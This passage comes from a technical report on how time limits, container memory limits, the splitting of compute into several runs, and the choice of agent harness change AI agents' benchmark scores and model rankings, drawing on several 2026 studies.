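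In 135 of the 150 runs, the agent improved its best score during the second half. That count includes tiny improvements, and a best score can't fall, so it overstates the value of the extra hours. Improvements after long plateaus are more informative. In 51 runs, the agent set a new best after going at least a quarter of its time without one, and in 29 of those the new score was more than 1% higher. On a task about compressing data during video generation, Qwen 3.8 Flash's best score stayed at 6.05 for nearly seven hours and then rose to 8.58, a 42% improvement that an evaluator would have missed by ending the run after six hours without improvement.

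### When only the stated limit matters

On the OWE-Bench aircraft task, Cole and colleagues found that Opus 5.5 scored 14.3 points higher with an eight-hour limit than with a four-hour limit (95% confidence interval 8.2 to 20.7). No run reached its limit, so the two conditions effectively differed only in their instructions.

Retroactively cutting off the eight-hour runs at four hours would have underestimated the effect of the deadline. Of the 48 eight-hour runs, which averaged about 41%, 38 finished within four hours and would have kept their full scores. If the other ten had typical scores, reducing them all to zero would have lowered the average by about 9 points, much less than the real difference.

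The way the agent used its twelve practice flights may explain the result. Opus used the last flight after a median of 79 minutes when it had eight hours, and after 51 minutes when it had four. With less time it used the flights faster, and it had little to do once they were gone. In a further test with sixteen hours, it spaced the flights about four times as far apart, worked for 8.9 hours on average instead of 2.5, and gained another 10.8 points (2.1 to 19.3). That comparison is slightly less clean because the sixteen-hour runs took place three days after the eight-hour ones.

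The effect also appeared on a storm-surge forecasting task. Opus scored 7.1 points higher with eight hours than with four (3.6 to 10.5), although 40 of its 48 eight-hour runs finished within four hours. The four-hour and eight-hour sets ran at the same time. An outage stopped 49 runs in the first batch, so Cole and colleagues reran the whole batch. They had decided to do this before seeing any scores. Rerunning only the affected runs could have favoured one condition.

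GLM-5.3 showed no such effect. On the aircraft task, it worked for about 1.6 hours whether it had eight hours or sixteen, and scored 0.153 and 0.149 out of 1, respectively. This was one task with 24 runs per condition, but it is enough to show that not all models plan around the deadline as Opus does.

Even for Opus, a shorter limit doesn't always change the approach. On the concrete-building and memory-layout tasks, Cole and colleagues compared finished half-length runs with snapshots taken halfway through full-length ones. The scores differed by only 1 point on average, with an interval from −4 to 2. The shorter limit seems to have changed little besides the length of the run, so scoring full-length runs at their halfway point would have given roughly the right result. But they chose this comparison after seeing the data, and an evaluator has no obvious way to know beforehand whether a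 task will behave like these two or like the aircraft task.

### Memory and processor limits

The computer an agent works on can change its score too. Anthropic investigated this in *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) after finding that its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the public leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

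Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. The software that runs the agent's isolated environment, or container, has one setting for the resources a container is guaranteed and another for the hard limit at which it is killed. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so a brief spike in memory use could end a run. The leaderboard used a different provider, which let containers briefly use more.

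Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six settings, from the strict limit to no limit, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. It reported error rates for three of the settings.

| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with the strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | No significant difference (p = 0.40) |
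| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Raising resources to as much as three times the recommended amount mainly reduced crashes. The score hardly changed, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway.

Beyond that point, the success rate rose by almost 4 points while the error rate fell by only 1.6. Even if every avoided crash had become a success, more than 2 points of the gain would remain unexplained. Anthropic attributes this to agents using approaches that only work with generous resources, such as installing large software libraries or running test suites that need a lot of memory. The benchmark then partly measures how well an agent uses a powerful machine.

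For example, on one task that involves fitting a statistical model, some agents start by installing the standard Python packages for data science. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other agents write the mathematics themselves using only Python's built-in library, which needs far less memory. Both approaches are reasonable, and the memory limit determines which one succeeds.

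It is hard to say whether a crash like this is an infrastructure error or a failure by the agent. If the agent chose a method that used up the memory, repeating the run gives it a chance to choose another, and excluding the run hides a weakness on small machines. Counting the crash as a failure seems fairer, as long as a user might plausibly have the same memory limit.

The threshold of three is only approximate. Scores rose by 6 points in total, with almost 4 of those points gained above the threshold. The other 2 or so were gained below it, an increase too small to distinguish from chance in this experiment. The threshold also depends on the tasks. When Anthropic gave agents up to five times the usual memory on 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten runs of each, scores rose by only 1.54 points. Anthropic saw the Terminal-Bench effect in several of its own models, though its size varied, and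 hasn't rigorously tested other companies' models.

Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify the guaranteed resources and the hard limit separately. It suggests setting them far enough apart to absorb spikes in use, but close enough that scores at the two settings differ by no more than noise. Until evaluators do this, it advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points unless the setups are documented and matched.

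How much an agent can do in eight hours also depends on the hardware. Anthropic noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because model servers respond more slowly when they are busy, although it didn't measure this formally. On OWE-Bench, the Claude models spent about half their time at the longer limits waiting for commands to finish. A faster processor would let them do more in the same number of hours, while the GPT models would probably gain more from a faster model server.

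### One long run or several short ones

An evaluator with a fixed amount of compute can spend it all on one run or divide it among several. If F(B) is the chance that a run succeeds within a budget B, the earlier formula for repeated attempts gives k independent runs of B/k each a combined chance of

1 − (1 − F(B/k))ᵏ

Suppose one run with the whole budget succeeds 60% of the time. Splitting the budget equally between two independent runs helps if each succeeds more than about 37% of the time. The chance that at least one succeeds is 70% if each succeeds 45% of the time, but only 51% if each succeeds 30% of the time. This assumes that someone can tell which run succeeded.

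The same reasoning applies to tasks with continuous scores. Dividing the budget raises the score if choosing the best of several runs adds more than shortening each run takes away. The best division varied between agents on RE-Bench, a 2024 benchmark that compares agents with human experts on research engineering. According to Cole and colleagues, some agents did best with many 30-minute attempts and others with fewer two-hour ones.

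Cole and colleagues tested the trade-off directly on five OWE-Bench tasks, with Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. They compared one full-length run with two half-length runs, submitting whichever half-length version scored better on the visible cases. They made this comparison 48 times for each model on each task, for a total of 1,440 runs. The table gives the results in percentage points, with the aircraft figures converted to the leaderboard's scale.

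| Task | Lost by halving the time | Regained by choosing | Two short runs against one long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending a language model's context | 17.8 | 5.1 | −12.7 |
| Aircraft design | 14.1 | 6.1 | −8.1 |
| Concrete buildings | 9.8 | 2.8 | −7.0 |
| Filling gaps in satellite images | 1.3 | 0.7 | −0.6 |
| Memory layout | 5.5 | 5.3 | −0.1 |
| Average | 9.7 | 4.0 | −5.7 |

The average loss was 5.7 points, with a 95% interval of 4.2 to 7.2. The last two tasks were effectively ties. The run that scored better on the visible cases also scored better on the hidden cases in only 69% of pairs. But poor selection isn't the main problem, because always choosing the better run would still have scored 3.4 points below the long run.

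Halving the time hurt the two models for different reasons. Sol used nearly all of its time in most runs, so it had fewer hours to work. Opus almost never ran out of time, but its half-length runs scored 10.9 points lower than its full-length ones. The experiment therefore measures both effects of a time limit at once. If Opus had been told that it had the full time in each short run, the result might have been closer.

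A different task gave the opposite result. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), agents working on a graph-classification problem averaged 52.0 after 6 hours and 52.7 after 12. The longer runs would have needed to gain about 3.4 points to justify doubling the time, so taking the best of several 6-hour runs was better. A team of two agents that tried different approaches for 6 hours each did better still, raising the average by 5.4 points with the same total agent time as one 12-hour run. The two results are compatible because the second half of the run added an average of 9.7 points in the earlier experiment and only 0.7 in this one.

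The best division can also lie between one long session and many short ones. *When Agents Slow Down* recommends ending each session at about the point where starting an independent one would gain more than continuing. On a puzzle about packing shapes, with 100 million tokens in total, that rule led to three sessions. They beat one long session by 264 Elo points and ten short ones by 355, so the odds that the three sessions would produce the better solution were about 4.6 to 1 and 7.7 to 1. The right length varied with the agent and the task, so an evaluator would need some long runs to find it.

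McFadyen and colleagues examined the question on five benchmarks by reusing their existing runs. For ten runs with a total budget of B, they cut each off at B/10 and counted the task as solved if any of the ten had succeeded by then. The table compares this with one run at the full cap, and its last column shows the total budget at which ten short runs overtook one long one.

| Benchmark | One run | Ten runs | Difference, in points | Ten runs better from |
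|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 28.3 | 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 18.9 | 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 6.3 | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 2.8 | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 2.8 | 23–30 million |

On short questions, an agent can produce a complete new answer in a few thousand tokens. On the other three benchmarks, it first has to explore files or run calculations, and a run with a tenth of the budget may end before it makes useful progress. On those benchmarks, ten short runs became the better choice only close to the cap.

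The two large gains need qualification because the runs had equal allowances but didn't necessarily use equal compute. Nearly all runs on HealthBench, and most on Humanity's Last Exam, ended because they succeeded or the agent repeated itself, long before the tokens ran out. Ten such runs can use several times as many tokens as one, even under the same total cap. In the OWE-Bench test, by contrast, two half-length runs used about as many agent-hours as one full-length run.

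Some of the 28 points on HealthBench may also be noise. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the judge's errors cancel out, which is true for averages but not for the best of ten attempts. Judge error is not a serious concern for Humanity's Last Exam. When they checked that benchmark's judge against two stronger ones, it had wrongly accepted only 1 of 2,186 incorrect answers, far too few to explain a gain of 19 points.

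Newer models gained less from separate attempts on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, three of the six models did worse with ten short runs than with one long run, as did Opus 4.6 on TerminalBench. This pattern is tentative because it comes from six models and only twelve FrontierMath problems, but it fits the OWE-Bench result, which came from even newer models. If agents keep getting better at using a long run, evaluations that use many short attempts will increasingly underestimate them.

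### When more time makes the final work worse

More time also gives an agent more chances to make good work worse. On the OWE-Bench aircraft task, some agents kept changing a design after it had peaked, and the final submission scored on average 4.7 points lower, on the task's 0 to 100 scale, than the best one from the same run. On the memory-layout task, the difference was 2.6 points.

Saving earlier versions doesn't solve this unless the agent can tell which one is best. Cole and colleagues took snapshots at several points in 576 runs on the building and memory-layout tasks, then chose the version with the best visible score. This changed the hidden score by less than 0.1 points. Choosing by hidden score would have added 2.8 points, although about half of that gain on the building task was grading noise.

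Many experiments can't detect such losses because they credit the agent with its best result so far. Hu and colleagues, McFadyen and colleagues, and *When Agents Slow Down* all do this, so the best stopping point can come earlier than their curves suggest for a user who receives only the last version.

### Isolating each effect

Evaluators can separate these effects by changing one thing at a time.

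| Effect to measure | What to change | What to hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting runs off | When the harness ends the run | The limit stated to the agent, the hardware |
| Planning around a deadline | The limit stated to the agent | The real cut-off, set so late that no run reaches it |
| Memory | The hard limit on memory | The processor, the time limit, the rule for scoring crashes |
| Dividing the compute | The number and length of runs | The total compute actually used, the rule for choosing a result |

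An evaluator can test the effect of a cut-off without misleading the agent by giving every run eight hours and saving a snapshot at four, as Cole and colleagues did on two tasks. Telling the agent it has eight hours and then stopping it after four would mislead it.

Comparisons of long and short runs also need to account for any allowance that stays the same regardless of run length. On the aircraft task, every run got twelve practice flights, so two half-length runs had 24 in total and the full-length run had 12. The full-length run still won, but if the half-length runs had won, the extra flights could have been the reason.

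Server conditions can change between batches, so it helps to mix the runs being compared. Cole and colleagues alternated full-length and half-length runs, so a slow model server or an outage would probably affect both.

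## Whether the harness changes which model looks best

On PaperBench, a change of harness raised o1's score and lowered Claude's, and on OWE-Bench a longer time limit changed which model led. Rankings survive, as mentioned earlier, when all the models move to a harness that helps them equally. An invented example compares equal gains with unequal ones:

| | Original harness | New harness, equal gains | New harness, unequal gains |
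|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 70% | 62% |
| Model B | 50% | 60% | 68% |
| A's lead | 10 points | 10 points | −6 points |

The first new harness adds 10 points to each score, so A's lead stays the same. The second adds 2 points to A's score and 18 to B's. The ranking reverses because B gains 16 points more than A, which is larger than A's original lead. *MedicalHarness* measures this kind of interaction.

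Even if a new harness raises both models' scores equally, comparing scores from different harnesses can mislead readers. If A runs in the original harness and B in the first new one, both score 60%, although A scores 10 points higher than B in each of those harnesses.

The second new harness reverses the ranking even though it helps both models. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) tested a package for managing context on 169 coding tasks. Every model produced more complete solutions with the package, but the gains differed in size. Whether such unequal gains change a ranking depends on how close the models' scores were to begin with.

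### Ready-made harnesses often score about the same

In February 2026, METR checked whether its two general-purpose harnesses, ReAct and Triframe, held models back. ReAct is a simple loop in which the agent acts, sees the result and acts again. Triframe has copies of the model suggest several actions and rate them, then carries out the best-rated one. METR compared both harnesses with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had tuned for their own models.

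Neither commercial harness gave a significantly longer time horizon. METR repeatedly resampled its data and counted how often each harness had the longer time horizon. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, which favours Triframe, but a significant difference at the usual 5% level would need a share below 2.5% or above 97.5%. These shares show how clearly the data favour one harness, not by how much, so a sizeable difference is still possible.

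METR acknowledged that its versions of the commercial harnesses were rough and might have needed more tokens, though a larger budget barely changed the one result it rechecked. It thought the GPT-5-Codex model might use Codex better than GPT-5 did, but doubted that this would more than double the time horizon. People mostly use these harnesses interactively, whereas METR's agents worked alone.

METR also had preliminary results suggesting that Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct than with Triframe, while GPT-5 did better with Triframe. If so, METR had compared the commercial harnesses with the default harness that suited each model better. Running both models on the same default harness would then have favoured Opus if it was ReAct and GPT-5 if it was Triframe.

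*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that harness effects are small, because it also measured how much results vary between identical runs. The study tested seven models on coding tasks from SWE-bench Verified in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line. Rerunning the same model in the same harness changed the outcome on a median of 13% of the 45 hardest tasks. Switching harnesses also changed 13% of outcomes, while switching models changed 26%.

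Four of the models also attempted a larger set of 445 tasks. The table averages any repeated runs. Opus 5.5's scores cover the 391 tasks it completed in all three harnesses.

| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.1% | 93.1% | 93.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 83.4% | 81.8% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 78.2% | 79.3% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 69.7% | 70.9% | 66.6% |

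The models finish in the same order in every harness. The largest harness effect is Qwen3.8's drop of 8 to 9 points in OpenCode, which shrinks its lead over Qwen3.6 but doesn't reverse it. A likely cause is the limit on the length of a single reply. When a reply hit the limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode didn't. Hitting the limit ended 34 OpenCode runs, 33 of which failed.

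The order is less stable among models with similar scores. On the 45 hardest tasks, HY4-Preview led DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash by 10 percentage points in mini-SWE-agent (an average of 25 tasks solved against 20.5) but trailed it by 10 in OpenCode (22.5 against 27). This reversal could be chance, because each average comes from only two runs, and Liu and Han calculate that one pair of runs on these tasks would detect a 13-point difference between harnesses only about half the time.

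Harness effects in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, compared each company's own harness with a neutral one, DeepAgents, on 80 private coding tasks with two runs each. With Claude Opus 4.8, the company's harness scored 1.25 points lower than the neutral one (95% interval −10.0 to 7.5). With GPT-5.5, it scored 1.25 points higher (−4.4 to 6.9). But with Opus, the company's harness scored 9 points lower on tasks from real software projects and almost 24 points higher on programming-contest problems.

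| Tasks and harness | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 61 software-project tasks, company's own harness | 37.7% | 41.8% |
| 61 software-project tasks, neutral harness | 46.7% | 40.2% |
| 19 contest problems, company's own harness | 84.2% | 100% |
| 19 contest problems, neutral harness | 60.5% | 100% |

On the software projects, GPT-5.5 leads by about 4 points when each model uses its own company's harness, and Opus leads by 6.5 when both use the neutral one. Either comparison could seem fair. Arjmandi split the tasks this way only after seeing the results, and the set overrepresents tasks on which the two companies' systems had disagreed, so the reversal needs a new test.

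### Some pairings do much better or worse

*When Agents Fail* reports clearer reversals. Zhang and colleagues ran every combination of four models and four harnesses on four benchmarks, with four runs of each task. The table shows average scores for two of the models.

| Benchmark and harness | DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|
| 45 SWE-bench tasks, Codex CLI | 36.1% | 30.6% |
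| 45 SWE-bench tasks, OpenCode | 32.2% | 62.8% |
| LOCA-Bench, Codex CLI | 50.7% | 87.0% |
| LOCA-Bench, OpenCode | 31.0% | 21.0% |

On SWE-bench, MiniMax trails in Codex CLI but leads by about 31 points in OpenCode. On LOCA-Bench, which tests planning over long contexts, it leads by 36 points in Codex CLI but trails by 10 in OpenCode. So neither harness gives MiniMax the lead on both benchmarks. The LOCA-Bench reversal is more convincing because both gaps are large and each average covers 300 runs.

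Starace's June 2026 study tested whether the effect of the harness shrinks as models improve. It ran five models in three harnesses on 139 questions from GAIA, a test of general assistants, with three attempts at each question. The harnesses were ReAct; Planner-Actor-Rater, which divides the work into three roles; and a design in which the model writes a plan before acting. The effect of the harness differed significantly between models (p < 0.0001).

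Before collecting the data, Starace predicted that more capable models would depend less on the harness. On the easier questions, the gap between the best and worst harness did shrink with capability, from 25 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. On the harder questions it didn't, with gaps of 26, 22 and 28 points for the same three models. But GPT-5.5's gap on the harder questions was only 6 points, so a strong model can have a small gap there too.

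Opus's 28-point gap between harnesses is the largest in the study, but its size depends on how the analysis treats errors. Anthropic's web tool sometimes returned an error that the evaluation software couldn't read, mainly in the two structured harnesses. The gap is 28 points when those runs are excluded and 14 when they count as failures. With the runs excluded, Opus trails Gemini 3.1 Pro by 56% to 69% with ReAct but leads it by 84% to 75% with Planner-Actor-Rater. Counting them as failures lowers Opus's Planner-Actor-Rater score to about 70%, so Gemini leads with both harnesses.

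ReAct also had a different set of tools from the other two harnesses, which may explain part of the gap. Starace turned reasoning off for every model, so the results are less representative of how people use them.

The reversal was even larger for two older models. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) moved seven benchmarks into one shared harness. On a customer-service benchmark, the published scores were 61.2% for GPT-4o and 20.0% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. In the shared harness, GPT-4o scored 28.7% and GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 55.7%. Judging by the logs, GPT-4o's longer replies seem to have delayed its tool calls or broken the required format. Current models may handle tool calls better, and the comparison used published scores instead of fresh runs in the original harness.

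In their post *Just a Wrapper?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues looked for ranking reversals by reanalysing results for 18 models from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. On ScienceAgentBench, a specialised harness consistently made models cheaper and more accurate, but on GAIA it helped some and hurt others. Rankings stayed mostly the same on SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark. On GAIA, the rank correlation between two harnesses (Kendall's τ) was only 0.17. This means that about 58% of model pairs kept their order, calculated as (1 + τ)/2, compared with the 50% expected from a random reshuffle.

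These figures can't show how much of the reordering is due to the harness, because some closely ranked models would also change places if the same harness were run again. The specialised harnesses may also be overfitted to their own benchmarks, in which case they may not do as well on others.

### One model at 62.7% and 99.9%

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) shows that the harness has a very large effect on a current model's score. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, and its score compares the agent's actions with those of human players. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

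| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The two best scores come from different reasoning settings, but the gap is almost as large when both harnesses use the maximum setting. The adapter was cheaper at every setting. It also used 49% fewer tokens on the games both harnesses solved.

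An earlier experiment helps explain the gap. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the official harness had lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and compacting the conversation raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut output tokens to about a sixth. OpenAI has an interest in settings that favour its models, but ARC Prize's own test of Astra also found a large gain.

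The harness changes how large Astra's lead over Sol appears, but not which model looks better. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% in the adapter with Sol's 7.8% in the Standard harness. When both models run in the Standard harness, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol scores 7.8%.

ARC Prize now plans to publish both kinds of score, clearly labeled. The Standard harness compares models under the same minimal conditions, while the adapter shows what a model can do with the context features its provider designed for it. A rival could beat Astra in the Standard harness but lose to it when each model uses its own provider's features, or the reverse. Astra's results alone can't show whether this happens.

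### Cost and the way runs fail

Harnesses with similar scores can differ greatly in how many tokens they use and in how their runs fail. Vats and Golev tested two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks (*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ICML 2026). For each model, pass rates differed between harnesses by 0 to 8 percentage points, and the 95% intervals included zero for all but the largest difference. Tokens used per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40.

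Each harness tended to fail in the same way with both models. Goose's failures were mostly reasoning errors. OpenHands-SDK's mostly involved poor checking of the work or reaching the turn limit, and OpenCode's involved idle loops or running out of time. A longer time limit might therefore help OpenCode much more than the other two, even with the same model.

In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang and colleagues introduce a measure that separates ending a run properly from solving the task. The Valid Completion Rate (VCR) is the share of runs that end normally and leave something the grader can evaluate, whether or not it is correct:

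VCR = (1/n) Σ NᵢVᵢ

Here n is the number of runs, Nᵢ is 1 if run i ended normally, and Vᵢ is 1 if the grader could use its result. If eight of ten runs end normally and one of those eight produces a result the grader can't use, the VCR is 70%, regardless of how many tasks the agent solved.

The VCR and the score together show where a harness loses points. In Kimi K2.7's ClawMark runs, described in the first section, valid runs in DeepAgents averaged about 77 points and invalid ones about 37, so more reliable endings might well raise the mean. In Codex CLI every run was valid, so the low score came from the quality of the work.

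A high VCR doesn't rule out early stopping, because an agent that stops too soon and submits a poor result has still completed a valid run. Giving credit only to valid runs can change which harness looks better. MiniMax scored 31.1% on SWE-bench in DeepAgents and 30.6% in Codex CLI, but counting only valid runs lowered the DeepAgents score to 25.6% and left the Codex CLI score unchanged.

Time limits raise the same problem. In Arjmandi's tests, 22 of the 81 runs that hit the time limit had already produced a correct solution. Eleven of those 22 came from Opus 4.8 in the neutral harness. If the grader had counted every timeout as a failure, as Arjmandi originally planned, Opus's score there would have been about 43% instead of 50%. The company's harness would then have led by more than 5 points instead of trailing by 1.25.

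### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement disappears once readers separate scores from costs. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports a factor of 40 in tokens, and Gundlach and colleagues report, in some cases, a factor of about 100 in the cost of reaching the same accuracy. Neither figure measures how much a model's score would change.

The harnesses also differ more in some studies than in others. All three harnesses in *What Does a Harness Buy?* let the model run commands in a software project and see the results, which may be most of what a strong coding model needs. The Standard harness for ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, withheld the model's earlier reasoning in a task that requires learning from experience.

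Poor integration can also look like a harness effect. Liu and Han cite a study in which the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. An evaluator who tested only the minimal version might have blamed the low score on the harness's design or the model.

Chance inflates the gap between the best and worst harness, because that gap can never be negative. If three harnesses were equally good and their measured scores had independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 3 points, the gap would average about 5 points. GPT-5.5's 6-point gap on the harder GAIA questions is therefore weak evidence of a harness effect. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the leads of 36 and 10 points on LOCA-Bench.

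### A crossed experiment with enough runs

Evaluators could find out how often rankings reverse by running four models of similar ability in four harnesses, including the companies' own. Running each of the 445 SWE-bench tasks twice with every combination of model and harness would take 14,240 runs, fewer than the 52,168 in *When Agents Fail*.

The rerun data from Liu and Han give a rough idea of what this experiment could detect. If reruns change 13% of outcomes and changing the harness adds no further variation, then with two runs per combination, the difference between two models' gains has a variance of 2 × 0.13/2 = 0.13 per task. Over 445 tasks, the standard error is √(0.13/445), or 1.7 percentage points. The experiment would detect a true difference of about 5 points 80% of the time, at the 5% significance level.

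Showing that a ranking reverses is harder, because each model has to lead in one of the harnesses by more than chance would explain. If changing the model changes 26% of outcomes, the experiment could reliably detect leads of about 6 points. Adding tasks would help more than rerunning the same ones, which would help only a little because about half of that variation comes from the models being good at different tasks.

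There are 36 ways to choose two of the four models and two of the four harnesses, so a few reversals would probably appear by chance. Evaluators could look for reversals on half of the tasks and then test only those reversals on the other half, although with fewer tasks in each half they could detect only larger leads.

They should also check every harness's connection to the benchmark, give all the harnesses the same token budget, and report the VCR beside the score. Running every combination once with native stopping and once with the same continuation rule would show whether a reversal comes from how the harnesses end runs. This would double the number of runs to 28,480, which would cost about $11,000 at the roughly $0.40 per run that Opus 5.5 cost on the hardest SWE-bench tasks.
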